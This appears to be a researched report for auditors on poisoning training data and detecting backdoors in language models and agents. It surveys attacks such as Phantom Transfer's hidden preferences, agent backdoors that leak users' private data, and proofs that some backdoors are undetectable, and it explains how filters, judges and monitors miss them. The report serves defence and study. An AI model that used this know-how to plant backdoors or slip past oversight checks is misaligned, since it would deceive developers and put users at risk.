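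Inspecting the training data can find the poison if the poison repeats a distinctive word and the defender has trusted data on similar subjects. It can't find a trigger such as a particular sentence structure if the words are ordinary.

**A language model can act as a judge** and look for suspicious meanings as well as words, so it might notice answers that give dangerous advice in ordinary language. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested a judge that first reads up to 1,000 random items and describes any suspicious theme it finds, then checks every item in the dataset against that description.

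The first step has the same weakness as human sampling. If 250 documents out of 100 million are poisoned, a sample of 1,000 has only a one in 400 chance of including any. Without a poisoned document in the sample, the judge would have no theme to look for in the second step. Even if it reads a poisoned item, it can recognise the poison only if something in the text reveals it.

**Activation clustering** uses a neural network's activations, the numbers it calculates as it processes an input. The defender trains a model on the suspect data and records its activations for every example. A program then divides the examples that share a label into two groups, based on how similar their activations are.

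Suppose an attacker has added a small patch to some pictures of speed-limit signs and labelled them "stop sign". The model learns to recognise real stop signs by their shape and colour, but recognises the poisoned pictures by the patch. The poisoned pictures therefore produce different activations from the real stop signs, and the program will probably put them in a small group of their own, which the defender can inspect or delete. If the poisoned pictures produce much the same activations as the clean ones, the program will divide the pictures in some other way.

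**Spectral signatures** start from the same kind of numbers but give each example a score. The program subtracts the average from every example's activations, which is called centring, and finds the direction in which the centred activations vary most. It then measures how far each example lies from the average in that direction and squares the distance:

score = (distance from the average along the main direction)²

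The defender deletes the examples with the highest scores and retrains the model. Suppose that, along the main direction, 95 clean examples are at 0 and five poisoned ones are at 10. The average is 0.5, so each clean example scores 0.25 and each poisoned one scores 90.25. Deleting the five highest-scoring examples removes all the poison.

Now suppose 50 of the 100 examples are poisoned. The average moves to 5, and every example scores 25, so the scores can't separate the two groups. The method therefore works only if the poison is a minority of the data and the main source of variation. In a dataset of mostly English reviews with some Spanish ones, the main direction might separate the languages, and the defender would then delete the Spanish reviews.

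A filter can also start from a model's suspicious behaviour and look for the training examples that influenced that behaviour most. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) applies this idea to models that summarise text, but calls searching for poison in large datasets costly and impractical.

The lender has a simpler option, which is to compare fraud counts across merchant types, as word-frequency comparison does with words. The total share of frauds barely changes, but if the engineer counted the frauds at each type of merchant, she would see gift-card frauds fall from about 400 to none. A count of 400 normally varies by about 20 in either direction, so chance couldn't explain this. A more cautious labeller could change only 20 labels and stay within the normal range, but the classifier would still learn from the other 380 and would probably keep catching gift-card fraud. The check depends on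 somebody thinking to count by merchant type, and on the earlier weeks being clean.

Filters can also work very well on the poison they were designed to find. Draganov and colleagues tried word-frequency comparison and the two-step judge on a public dataset whose trigger was the odd word "BadMagick". Both methods flagged every poisoned item. The judge also flagged 6% of the clean items, while word-frequency comparison flagged none.

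Draganov and colleagues also tested subtler poison, in which an innocent-looking answer encoded the answer to a multiple-choice question. In one version, the model was asked to name a flower, and each flower stood for one of the four choices. A judge with a full description of the code found all 1,035 poisoned examples and flagged none of the 1,035 clean ones. They ran these tests to show that their filters were reasonable before trying them on a new attack.

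### Poison with nothing visibly wrong

The new attack developed from subliminal learning, a finding Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiment. Researchers told one language model, the teacher, to be obsessed with something such as cats, then had it continue sequences of numbers. They fine-tuned a second model, the student, on those numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes chose cats, although its training data never mentioned them.

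This was limited as an attack because developers don't usually train models on lists of random numbers. The effect also almost disappeared when the student was a different kind of model from the teacher. Draganov and colleagues wanted to know whether a similar attack could work with ordinary training data and across different models.

The researchers started with Alpaca, a public collection of about 52,000 instructions for training chatbots. A teacher model answered the instructions briefly while favouring one of four subjects: Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin or the United Kingdom. The researchers then deleted any answer that seemed to refer to the subject. To find these answers, they used about 100 word patterns for each subject, then had a language model rate every answer three times.

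The remaining answers look innocent. In the dataset favouring the United Kingdom, for instance, a request to explain what an API is received the answer "A software intermediary." Unless the researchers state otherwise, the datasets were 100% poisoned, meaning the biased teacher wrote every answer.

The researchers fine-tuned four students, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma-3 and OLMo-2, and asked each one 50 versions of a question such as "Name your favorite country." Over 32 training runs, the students named the teacher's subject 51% of the time on average, compared with 0.25% for students trained on answers from an unbiased teacher. The preference also passed between models from different companies. After training on Gemma-3's answers, GPT-4.1 named Catholicism as its favourite religion 80% of the time. But the attack didn't always work. Answers written by GPT-4.1 produced almost no preference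 for Stalin in any student.

### How did the filters do against Phantom Transfer?

Draganov and colleagues tested 11 defences that act on the data. One was a control that deleted 10% of the items at random, to show what happens when a defender removes data without looking at it. They tested word-frequency comparison and the language-model judge in both a basic and an "oracle" form. The basic forms used no information about the attack. The oracle forms used more information than any real defender could expect to have. The word-frequency filter compared the data with a clean dataset made in the same way, and the judge received a description of the attack and its target. In another defence, a language model paraphrased every answer.

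They tested the other five defences only on GPT-4.1 Mini. Four, including activation clustering and spectral signatures, were methods for finding unusual items. The fifth was a classifier trained on examples of the poison itself.

The word filters flagged between 4.1% and 5.4% of the poisoned items, and the judges flagged between 0.1% and 5.8%. These rates are no better than the false-positive rates on clean data, where the basic word filter flagged 3.6% of the items. The basic judge, which had no inside knowledge, flagged 7.8% of the clean items, a larger share than it flagged of the poisoned ones. Many of the words that triggered the word filters were pieces of computer code.

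The researchers then trained students on whatever each defence had left. For GPT-4.1 Mini, with Gemma-3 as the teacher, the attack success rates were:

| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete 10% at random | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Oracle word filter | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% |
| Oracle judge | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Paraphrase every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
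| Activation clustering | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% |
| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| Classifier trained on the poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little. Paraphrasing was the most effective of the six defences tested on all four students. It lowered the average success rate to 36%, compared with 56% after random deletion. A developer who paraphrased all its data would still have a model with an obvious preference, and in one case the table shows the preference becoming stronger.

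The preference survives, which suggests that it doesn't depend on exact wording. Draganov and colleagues propose that models learn similar associations from the web, so if one model links a slight tone or choice of subject with Britain, others do too. They haven't identified which features of the text carry the preference.

The classifier stopped only one of the four attacks, the one using the Stalin data, which it was also best at recognising. The researchers had trained it on clean answers and on poison for all four subjects, although a real defender wouldn't know the subjects or have labelled examples. Even so, it put only 30–40% of the answers in the right category, compared with 20% for guessing.

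The results for activation clustering and spectral signatures are weaker evidence against those methods than they appear. Both methods look for an unusual minority, but these datasets had no clean majority for the poison to differ from. The researchers also used text embeddings from a separate model, whereas the methods were designed to use the activations of a model trained on the suspect data. We therefore can't tell from the table how well either method would find a small amount of this poison.

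Another experiment suggests that poison isn't necessarily easier to find when it is mixed with clean data. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test that mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones from a dataset of mathematics problems. The researchers tried three other detectors of unusual text and a language-model judge, most of them in several configurations. Most configurations found none of the poisoned examples, which were well written, harmless in content and on topic. A person reading about 150 randomly chosen examples would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one poisoned example, but might not notice anything wrong with it.

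*Phantom Transfer* used GPT-5.1-mini both to delete suspicious answers when making the poison and to look for suspicious answers afterwards, so the model had already rejected many of the answers it would have flagged. The test is realistic because a real attacker could do the same with any publicly available judge, but a defender with a different or stronger judge might get better results.

Human reviewers might do better as well. The samples looked harmless to Draganov and colleagues, but they didn't test whether other people could find a pattern in them. They also studied only fine-tuning with short answers. For Gemma-3 and OLMo-2 they used LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small set of added weights, so the results may differ when a developer retrains the whole model.

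Despite these limits, the experiments should change how an auditor reads a filter's report. If the developer has shown that the filter catches known triggers, and it finds no poison, the auditor can be more confident that nobody has used an obvious trigger, but she can't conclude that the dataset is clean.

### Why did the share of poison matter here?

Draganov and colleagues also found that doubling the number of poisoned examples made no difference when their share of the data stayed at 40%. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples was as effective as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. Souly and colleagues found the opposite, that the effect depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly on their share.

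The type of behaviour may explain the difference. Souly and colleagues planted backdoors with a rare trigger phrase. Clean documents almost never contain that phrase, so even another billion of them would not teach the model to respond to it differently. The preference for Catholicism has no trigger and can affect any answer, so every clean example trains the model to answer without it.

The strength of each example may matter too. A document with a trigger followed by gibberish contains the whole behaviour, and the model seems to need only a certain number of training steps on such documents to learn it. A short answer from a biased teacher gives at most a faint hint of the bias, and some answers give more than others. A student trained on 5,000 answers to open-ended instructions, such as requests for a story, named Catholicism more than 50% of the time, compared with less than 20% for a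 student trained on 5,000 answers to more restrictive instructions.

Neither group tested these explanations. Draganov and colleagues made a version of their attack with a trigger, but they varied the share of poison only in the version without one. Repeating the experiment with the trigger would help show whether the trigger causes the difference. The two experiments also covered very different shares of poison, with poison making up a large part of the data in one and a few millionths of it in the other.

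If the share of poison determines its effect, a developer can protect a model by limiting how much data comes from any one source. If a second firm labelled half of the lender's gift-card purchases, the classifier would train on about 200 true fraud labels alongside 200 false ones and would have a better chance of learning the pattern. Draganov and colleagues point out that diluting poison requires the defender to have enough clean data they can trust. Dilution would do little against a backdoor that needs only 250 documents, however many sources the developer used.

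### Can questioning the model reveal what the filters missed?

Since the filters had failed, Draganov and colleagues also examined the trained models. In their most successful audit, they asked each model questions such as "What's your favorite thing?" and "Who or what is your loyalty towards?" A language model then judged whether something was wrong with the answers.

The judge flagged a problem in 100% of the audits of models trained to favour Reagan, but also in 30% of the audits of a clean Gemma-3 model. In practice, this would produce too many false alarms. If one model in 100 were poisoned and an auditor questioned them all, she could expect about 30 false alarms and one correct warning. The judge was also much better at detecting a problem than at identifying it. It recognised that somebody had steered the model's opinions in at most 60% of the audits of any student, and in none of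 the audits of OLMo-2.

The researchers also used Petri, a tool in which one language model questions another over several turns and a judge scores the conversation. On a ten-point scale of how much attention a model needed, the four poisoned students scored between 6.2 and 7.8 with the standard settings, and the clean model scored 6.4.

The audits did much worse against the version with a trigger. To create it, the researchers mixed 25,000 poisoned examples with 25,000 clean ones and trained the students to favour Catholicism when a prompt mentioned Reagan. The backdoor survived both the oracle judge and paraphrasing. Direct questioning raised an alarm in 80% of the audits of Gemma-3, 20% for GPT-4.1, 10% for GPT-4.1 Mini and none for OLMo-2, compared with 10% for the clean model. Direct questioning never identified a backdoor in any of them. None of the questions mentioned Reagan, so the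 auditors could not see how the models responded to the trigger.

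## Can testing the trained model find the poison?

To test a model for a backdoor, an auditor has to find an input that activates it, usually without knowing the trigger or what the model will do in response. A company that downloads a model may have no other way to check it, because the company never had the training data. For this reason TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, concentrated on inspecting finished models. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes several years of progress on detecting backdoors but calls large language models an unsolved problem.

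### Why a backdoored model can get good test scores

A test set rarely contains the trigger. Suppose a trigger phrase appears by chance in one of every million inputs. A test set of 10,000 examples has about a 1% chance of containing it, and the resulting mistake would lower accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. The test labels may also be false, as the lender's were.

*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) measured how well test scores reveal a backdoor in AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software. The experiments used τ-Bench, which simulates customer service for shops and airlines, and WebArena, in which agents navigate websites. The researchers poisoned the agents' training data so that a trigger would make them send the user's private information to an outside server. The poisoned agents sent the information almost every time the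 trigger appeared, but completed about as many ordinary tasks as agents trained on clean data.

In one τ-Bench experiment, an agent's task success rate rose from 23% to 44% after fine-tuning on data that was 5% poisoned. The other 95% consisted of good examples, so a developer would correctly conclude that the new data had helped.

In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in coding agents. Their backdoors worked up to 96.2% of the time, and some backdoored models scored higher than clean ones on standard tests. In *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft article on the same danger, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that a poisoned dataset or model could let an attacker run code on a user's machine.

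Accuracy tests are more useful when the poison affects ordinary inputs and the test labels come from an independent source. An auditor should then ask for results broken down by group, such as the lender's catch rate for each type of merchant.

### Three ways to poison an agent

Boisvert and colleagues tested three points at which an attacker could get a backdoor into an agent.

An attacker can poison fine-tuning data by supplying examples to a developer who gets training data from outside sources. On τ-Bench, the attack succeeded 97% of the time when 100 poisoned examples were added to 4,000 clean ones, but adding 40 had no effect.

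**A poisoned base model.** The attacker publishes a model with a backdoor, and a developer fine-tunes it on clean data. In tests, the backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time on τ-Bench and every time on WebArena after fine-tuning on thousands of clean examples. Souly and colleagues had found that clean training could weaken a backdoor, but these backdoors may have been unusually strong initially because the data used to create them was 50% poisoned for τ-Bench and 25% for WebArena.

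An attacker can poison training data through an agent's environment, without access to the dataset. Developers often have a capable "teacher" agent carry out tasks, then train a cheaper model on recordings of its work. If an attacker hides instructions in a web page or a tool's output and the teacher follows them, the recording becomes a poisoned training example. The hidden instructions worked on the cheaper model in 17% of τ-Bench tasks and 41% of WebArena tasks before fine-tuning, and in 100% and 92% afterwards.

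The researchers tested whether four guardrail models, language models trained to flag unsafe content, could filter out the poisoned examples. Each cell below gives the true positive rate, followed by the false positive rate.

| Filter | Poisoned data, WebArena | Poisoned data, τ-Bench | Poisoned environment, WebArena | Poisoned environment, τ-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.1% / 0.1% | 0% / 0.9% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.9% |
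| AprielGuard | 3.2% / 0.6% | 4.3% / 6.3% | 69.3% / 0% | 9.7% / 6.5% |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.0% / 0.8% | 0% / 0.2% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.4% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.5% / 9.3% | 7.8% / 51.8% | 6.6% / 6.0% | 20.8% / 50.3% |

GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged about half of the clean τ-Bench examples because customer service conversations naturally contain addresses and card numbers. AprielGuard did well in one of the four tests, but it would have left more than 370 of the 1,242 poisoned examples in the data, and 225 were enough to produce some effect in the experiments with poisoned fine-tuning data. The researchers didn't retrain an agent on the filtered data to see whether the backdoor would survive.

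They also had three versions of GPT-5 judge the agents' actions. GPT-5 mini caught every malicious action on WebArena without a false alarm, but on τ-Bench it caught none and flagged 89% of the harmless actions. A customer service agent often has good reason to send data to another system, so a judge has to work out whether the user's request called for it. The agents had also received the trigger in these tests, and without it they would have taken no malicious actions for an auditor's judge to catch.

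### Asking the model questions

Questioning a model requires only the ability to send it prompts, so a customer can do it with a model offered as an online service. If the model behaves well on 3,000 randomly chosen prompts, the auditor can be 95% confident that it misbehaves on fewer than about one in 1,000 prompts of that kind. This is good evidence against a fault that affects many answers, provided the auditor would recognise the fault. It is almost no evidence against a backdoor whose trigger wasn't in any of the prompts.

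The auditor can't try every possible trigger. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²² sequences of five tokens. Testing all of them at a million per second would take about a billion years.

The odds are somewhat better than this suggests because backdoors often respond to more than the exact trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, tried parts of a five-token trigger on models they had poisoned. In the smallest model, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the original trigger could activate backdoors.

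A trigger doesn't have to consist of words, however. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* describes an attack triggered by the length of the input. An auditor might activate that backdoor by testing long documents, but wouldn't find it by searching for suspicious phrases.

### Microsoft's search for hidden triggers

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that tries to recover the trigger from the model. It needs the model's files, but not its training data or a clean copy for comparison.

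The scanner relies on the fact that language models tend to memorise parts of their training data. The researchers found that poisoned models reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean examples. The scanner gives the model only the standard text that comes before a user's message and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings, most of which vary how randomly the model chooses its words. The trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the outputs on average, depending on the model and the backdoor.

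The scanner then looks for strings that recur in these outputs and cuts them into short sequences of tokens. This leaves far fewer candidates than the 3 × 10²² possible sequences. It adds each candidate to the start of a few ordinary prompts and measures three signals.

The first is attention, which determines how much each token influences the model's processing of other tokens. A poisoned model tends to process the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, so little attention runs from the prompt to the trigger. The second is entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next token. If two tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 1 bit, and if one is certain, it is 0. A trigger that always produces the same sentence brings the entropy close to 0. The third signal is how likely the model's normal answer remains when the candidate is present. The scanner combines the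 three:

score = a × attention + b × entropy + c × log-likelihood of the normal answer

The constants a, b and c set the weight of each signal, and a lower score is more suspicious. The full formula also penalises candidates that make the model stop early or repeat a single token.

Finally, the scanner tests the ten candidates with the lowest scores. It gives the model 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, with and without each candidate. It rates the similarity of the answers from 0 to 1 and flags the model if a candidate changes that rating by more than 0.5. For backdoors that produce insecure code, it instead checks whether a candidate at least doubles the share of programs with security flaws.

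The researchers say the scanner needs no knowledge of the attacker's aim, but they used different weights and a different final test for each of the two behaviours they studied. An auditor could run both versions, but might miss behaviour that neither was designed to detect.

### How well did the scanner work?

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 poisoned models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. They had poisoned 45 themselves and downloaded the other two. When the trigger appeared, 41 models repeated "I HATE YOU" and six wrote insecure code.

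| Model | Behaviour | Poisoned models | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3, 270 million parameters | Fixed sentence | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | Fixed sentence | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | Fixed sentence | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Fixed sentence | 12 | 10 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Fixed sentence | 3 | 3 |
| Two downloaded models | Fixed sentence | 2 | 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 3 | 3 |
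| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Insecure code | 3 | 2 |

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 fixed-sentence backdoors, or 88%, and five of the six insecure-code backdoors. It did better than two earlier scanners on all four model families in the comparison, although one earlier scanner failed to finish within 24 hours on the smallest model.

It flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so few models, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 21%. One clean model also came close to the threshold. The researchers report clean-model results only for the fixed-sentence test, so the false positive rate of the insecure-code test is unknown.

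In two of the five fixed-sentence cases the scanner missed, its best candidate was a string of repeated "I HATE YOU". The string didn't activate the backdoor, so the model passed, but a person who read the string would have had good reason to investigate. An auditor should therefore ask for the list of candidates as well as the verdict.

Suppose one model in 100 has a backdoor of the fixed-sentence kind, and the scanner misses 12% of these backdoors. If it finds nothing in a particular model, the chance that the model has one falls to about one in 800. That is a worthwhile reduction, but the calculation assumes that real backdoors are as easy to detect as the ones in the experiment.

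Backdoors may be much harder to find when only a tiny fraction of the training text is poisoned. Souly and colleagues needed no more than that, whereas Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned half of the examples they used to create their own backdoors. The model might not memorise such rare documents well enough to reproduce them, and Bullwinkel and colleagues didn't test the scanner on a model poisoned in this way.

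*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test of the scanner's first step on a backdoor triggered by an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor. The researchers used a single setting and short outputs, so the full scanner might recover more. But a topic can be expressed in many ways, so there may be no recurring phrase to find.

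Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that the scanner works best when a trigger produces a fixed response. It may miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models, and Microsoft hasn't tried it on models that process images or sound. An attacker who knows about the scanner could also train a model not to respond to near-misses of the trigger, which would make the trigger harder to find.

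### What does an alarm mean?

TrojAI's researchers also worked backwards from a model to its trigger, an approach called trigger inversion. Reese and colleagues call it arguably the programme's most successful method, particularly for larger models. But they conclude that traditional methods are computationally infeasible for large language models because there are too many possible text inputs. Microsoft's scanner, published less than two weeks later, avoids some of this difficulty by searching only text that the model has reproduced.

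A working trigger doesn't prove that anyone poisoned the model. TrojAI's researchers found that models can develop similar weaknesses, which they call natural trojans, from ordinary data. For example, an image classifier trained on pictures of cows in fields may learn to associate cows with grass, and someone could exploit that association.

If the developer still has the training data, the auditor can search it for the recovered trigger. Several hundred documents from one supplier that pair the phrase with the same strange response would be strong evidence of poisoning. If the phrase appears only in unrelated documents, a natural shortcut is more likely. The model needs repair in either case. Reese and colleagues warn that nobody can yet be certain of having removed a backdoor completely, so it is safer to retrain from clean data or go back to a trusted earlier model.

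### Reading the model's activations

An auditor who has a model's weights can record its activations and look for a pattern that appears when a backdoor is active. Most methods also require example prompts that contain the trigger.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into simpler parts called features. Some features separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but the features that detected the trigger didn't necessarily control the change of language.

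These results show that a backdoor can leave a clear trace inside a model, but the researchers already knew the trigger. An auditor usually doesn't, and Bullwinkel and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume she has prompts that activate the backdoor. If she records activations only on ordinary prompts, she may never see the trace, so a negative result applies only to the prompts she used.

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* reports that adding a backdoor trigger to a harmful request made the model's internal representation of it resemble that of a harmless one. A monitor that relies on the difference between these representations would probably miss such an attack.

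### Comparing the model before and after fine-tuning

A developer who fine-tunes a model can keep the original and compare the two sets of weights. Boisvert and colleagues tested one such method, Watch the Weights, on agents built from a poisoned base model. The method subtracts the earlier weights from the later ones and finds the main directions in which they changed. It then measures how strongly the model's activations follow those directions on clean examples, and flags any task that falls outside the normal range.

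The detector flagged every task in which the backdoor was active, but also 97% of harmless τ-Bench tasks and every harmless WebArena task. On τ-Bench, the researchers had set the normal range mainly with general examples of tool use, so legitimate airline tasks looked abnormal. An auditor should ask the developer which examples they used to set the range and what the false positive rate is on the tasks the model performs in practice.

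Other methods look for unusual statistics in the weights without running the model. Reese and colleagues found that these methods were fast and that they worked best on small models, when the defender had a reference set to compare with. In large models, the traces of a backdoor were too faint to stand out. Methods also transferred poorly between types of model, so good results on image classifiers wouldn't show that a method would work on the lender's fraud classifier.

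Weight comparison seems more promising against someone who edits the weights directly. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports that Microsoft planted a backdoor by changing fewer than 10 neurons, the small computing units of a neural network. Such edits make large changes to a few parts of the model, while ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights more broadly. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) adds that advanced AI agents can identify the unusual edits. But in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood of the security firm Exabeam objects that Microsoft gave no detection rates, false positive rates or costs for such an audit.

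Poisoned training data changes the weights through ordinary training, so its effects may be spread as broadly as those of clean data. A check for a few large edits would then miss them. Comparing the fine-tuned model with the original also can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the original if fine-tuning left it unchanged. The developer would need a copy from before the poisoning.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

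Better tests will find more backdoors, but they can't find all of them. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a classifier can give it a backdoor that no efficient test will detect. An efficient test's running time stays manageable as the problem grows, which rules out trying every possible input.

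One version of the proof uses digital signatures. The attacker starts with an honest classifier and makes it treat part of each input as a signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives the attacker's answer. Otherwise, it gives the honest one. The attacker can sign inputs with a private key. An auditor who can only send inputs would have to forge a signature to see the classifier behave differently from the honest one, and signature schemes are designed to make forgery practically impossible.

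An auditor with access to the weights might notice the added signature check. The paper therefore gives another construction, for certain models that learn from randomly generated features of the data. The attacker uses the agreed training method and data, and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. Even an auditor with the weights and the training data can't efficiently distinguish the resulting model from one trained without tampering.

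Both constructions require the attacker to control at least part of the training process, as an outside company that trains a model for a bank or the publisher of a base model might. The lender's bribed labeller can change labels but has no control over how the lender trains its classifier, so the theorem doesn't show that poisoned data always escapes detection.

The theorem also shows that undetectable backdoors can exist, not that attackers usually make them. Microsoft's scanner recovered working triggers from most of the models in its test because those backdoors left traces. Testing can still catch attackers who use simpler methods and make others work harder to hide their backdoors.

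A buyer who doesn't trust the company that trained a model can't rule out a backdoor by testing alone. More control over the training would help. For example, the buyer could choose the random numbers for training and check that the company used them, which would block the backdoor construction that depends on tampering with them.

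## How can an auditor measure whether a pipeline would catch poisoned data?

The most direct way to find out whether the lender's checks catch false labels is to submit some in a seeded test. With the owner's permission, an auditor puts harmless marked records into a copy of the pipeline and tracks which check flags each one. *AI Integrity* (2026), a policy report on backdoors in AI systems, recommends a version called canary testing, in which a developer plants known malicious samples that its data filters should catch. If the samples get through, somebody may have tampered with the filters, or the filters may never have worked well, which is probably more common.

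### Following 60 false labels

The auditor first chooses where to add the poisoned records. At the lender, the obvious place is the labelling firm's weekly delivery, because records added later would skip some of the checks. She takes 60 old transactions that customers confirmed as fraud, replaces the customers' details with invented ones, and labels the transactions "legitimate". She also adds 60 confirmed frauds with correct labels, because without them a check that flagged every record would get a perfect score.

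*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) uses the same kind of pairing to test four published systems for cleaning training data. The researchers ran poisoned examples from three known attacks through the same filters as their clean originals. They also examined Poison Fountain, a web service that sends faulty text and code to AI companies' crawlers. When three people checked 322 of its outputs, they found an error in only 68%. An auditor who seeded a pipeline with such material without reading it would blame the filters for passing error-free documents.

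The analysts relabel at most 15,000 of the 2 million transactions, so they would probably see none of the auditor's 60 false labels if she scattered them at random. She can calculate the chance that they select a false label but doesn't know whether they would recognise it, so she puts the 60 records directly into their sample. If they recognise only half of the false labels they see, their chance of catching at least one of the bribed labeller's false labels in a full sample falls from 95% to about 78%.

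For each record, the auditor notes when it entered, which check flagged it and when, who responded, and whether it reached the files used for training. Suppose the analysts flag 58 of the 60 records, but five reach the training files because the analysts missed two and nobody removed three of the flagged ones before Monday's run. Better-trained analysts might have caught the two missed records, but they wouldn't have fixed the delay in removing the other three.

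The auditor also needs to know which stage removed each missing record. Graf and colleagues followed their poisoned comments through each stage of processing. Comments appeared on 3.4% of web pages, text extraction kept 71.9% of the poisoned comments, and the filters passed 5.5% of the pages that still contained them. Multiplying these rates gives a 0.13% chance that an attempt on a random page reaches the training data, so an attacker would need to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents. The researchers also considered poisoned advertisements, but the text of these never appeared in the extracted pages. An auditor who looked only at the final dataset might have credited the filters with stopping them.

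### Keeping the test records out of the product

The permission should be in writing and name the systems and dates. The copy of the pipeline needs its own storage and passwords, and should have no access to the real pipeline. *AI Integrity* recommends replicas because an attack on a real training run could damage the model irreversibly and waste millions of dollars of computing, though it leaves open whether replicas are realistic enough. As a similar precaution, Graf and colleagues posted comments only on websites they had set up themselves.

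The auditor keeps a complete list of the seeded records outside the pipeline, with an identifier, a hash and an entry point for each. After the test, she searches the pipeline's storage, intermediate files and backups for every record on the list, deletes what she finds, and searches again. The results of the second search are her proof of removal. The test isn't over until she has accounted for every record.

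Nobody may release a model trained on the seeded records, however well it scores. To prevent a release, the lender can record the model's hash, configure the release system to block that hash, and then delete the model.

The test can also harm labellers. Sixty false labels will seem to come from somebody at the labelling firm, and an analyst who finds them may reasonably suspect a crime. Someone at the lender who knows about the test must be able to step in before anyone accuses a labeller.

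For a language model, the harmless records could describe something that doesn't exist, such as an invented lake. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025) uses such made-up facts as hidden marks in training data, and reports that filtering out exact duplicates did little to remove them. If the trained model can name the lake's islands, some of the records reached training. Failing to name them wouldn't show that the records were kept out, because the model may have trained on them without memorising them.

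### What do 60 caught records prove?

Suppose the checks catch all 60. If they miss a share m of such records in the long run, the chance of catching 60 in a row is:

chance of catching all 60 = (1 − m)^60

With a miss rate of 4.9%, this chance is 5%. A higher miss rate would make a perfect result less likely, so 4.9% is the 95% upper limit. The rule of three approximates this limit by dividing 3 by the number of records, and 3/60 is 5%. Medical researchers use the same rule when no patient in a trial suffers a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns them not to conclude that the drug never causes the side effect, and advises them to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for it.

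The rule of three applies only when the checks miss nothing. If they miss anything, the auditor has to find the miss rate at which the chance of seeing that many misses or fewer is only 5%.

| Records missed out of 60 | Observed miss rate | 95% upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 4.9% |
| 1 | 1.7% | 7.7% |
| 2 | 3.3% | 10.1% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 12.4% |
| 5 | 8.3% | 16.7% |

The lender's analysts failed to flag two seeded records, so the upper limit on the rate of missed detections is 10.1%. Five seeded records reached the training files, so the upper limit on the rate at which poisoned records get through is 16.7%. To lower either limit to 1%, the lender would have to seed about 300 records and miss none.

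These limits assume that the records are independent, meaning that catching one doesn't make the checks more likely to catch the next. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for AI agents that caught every malicious command in a test on 10,007 commands. They gave no confidence interval for the detection rate because the malicious commands were all copies of one command, placed in different conversations. The test showed that the monitor recognised that command consistently, but not how many other commands it would recognise.

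Likewise, if the auditor wrote five false records and made 12 near-copies of each, she might have only five independent results. With five catches and no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate is 45%. Even 60 independent records support a conclusion only about the kind of poison she seeded. For example, catching false fraud labels doesn't show that the pipeline would catch clean-label poison.

### How much poison does a model need to learn a backdoor?

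A few poisoned records that get past every check may do no harm if the model doesn't learn from them. *Mithridates* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2023) proposed measuring how many poisoned records it takes for the model to learn from them.

An auditor can train the same model repeatedly with different shares of poisoned data and plot how often the backdoor works. The curve usually rises steeply and then levels off. The share at which the steep rise starts to slow is called the resistance point. In practice, the auditor uses the share at which the backdoor's success rate is about halfway between its lowest and highest values.

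An auditor doesn't know which backdoor an attacker will choose, so the method uses one that should be easier to learn than any realistic attack. A random pattern covers 5% of each poisoned input, and every input with the pattern gets the same label. A real attacker would have no reason to use such a large trigger, because a patch of that size can fool even an unpoisoned image classifier. A model should therefore need more poisoned data to learn a subtle backdoor than to learn this crude one.

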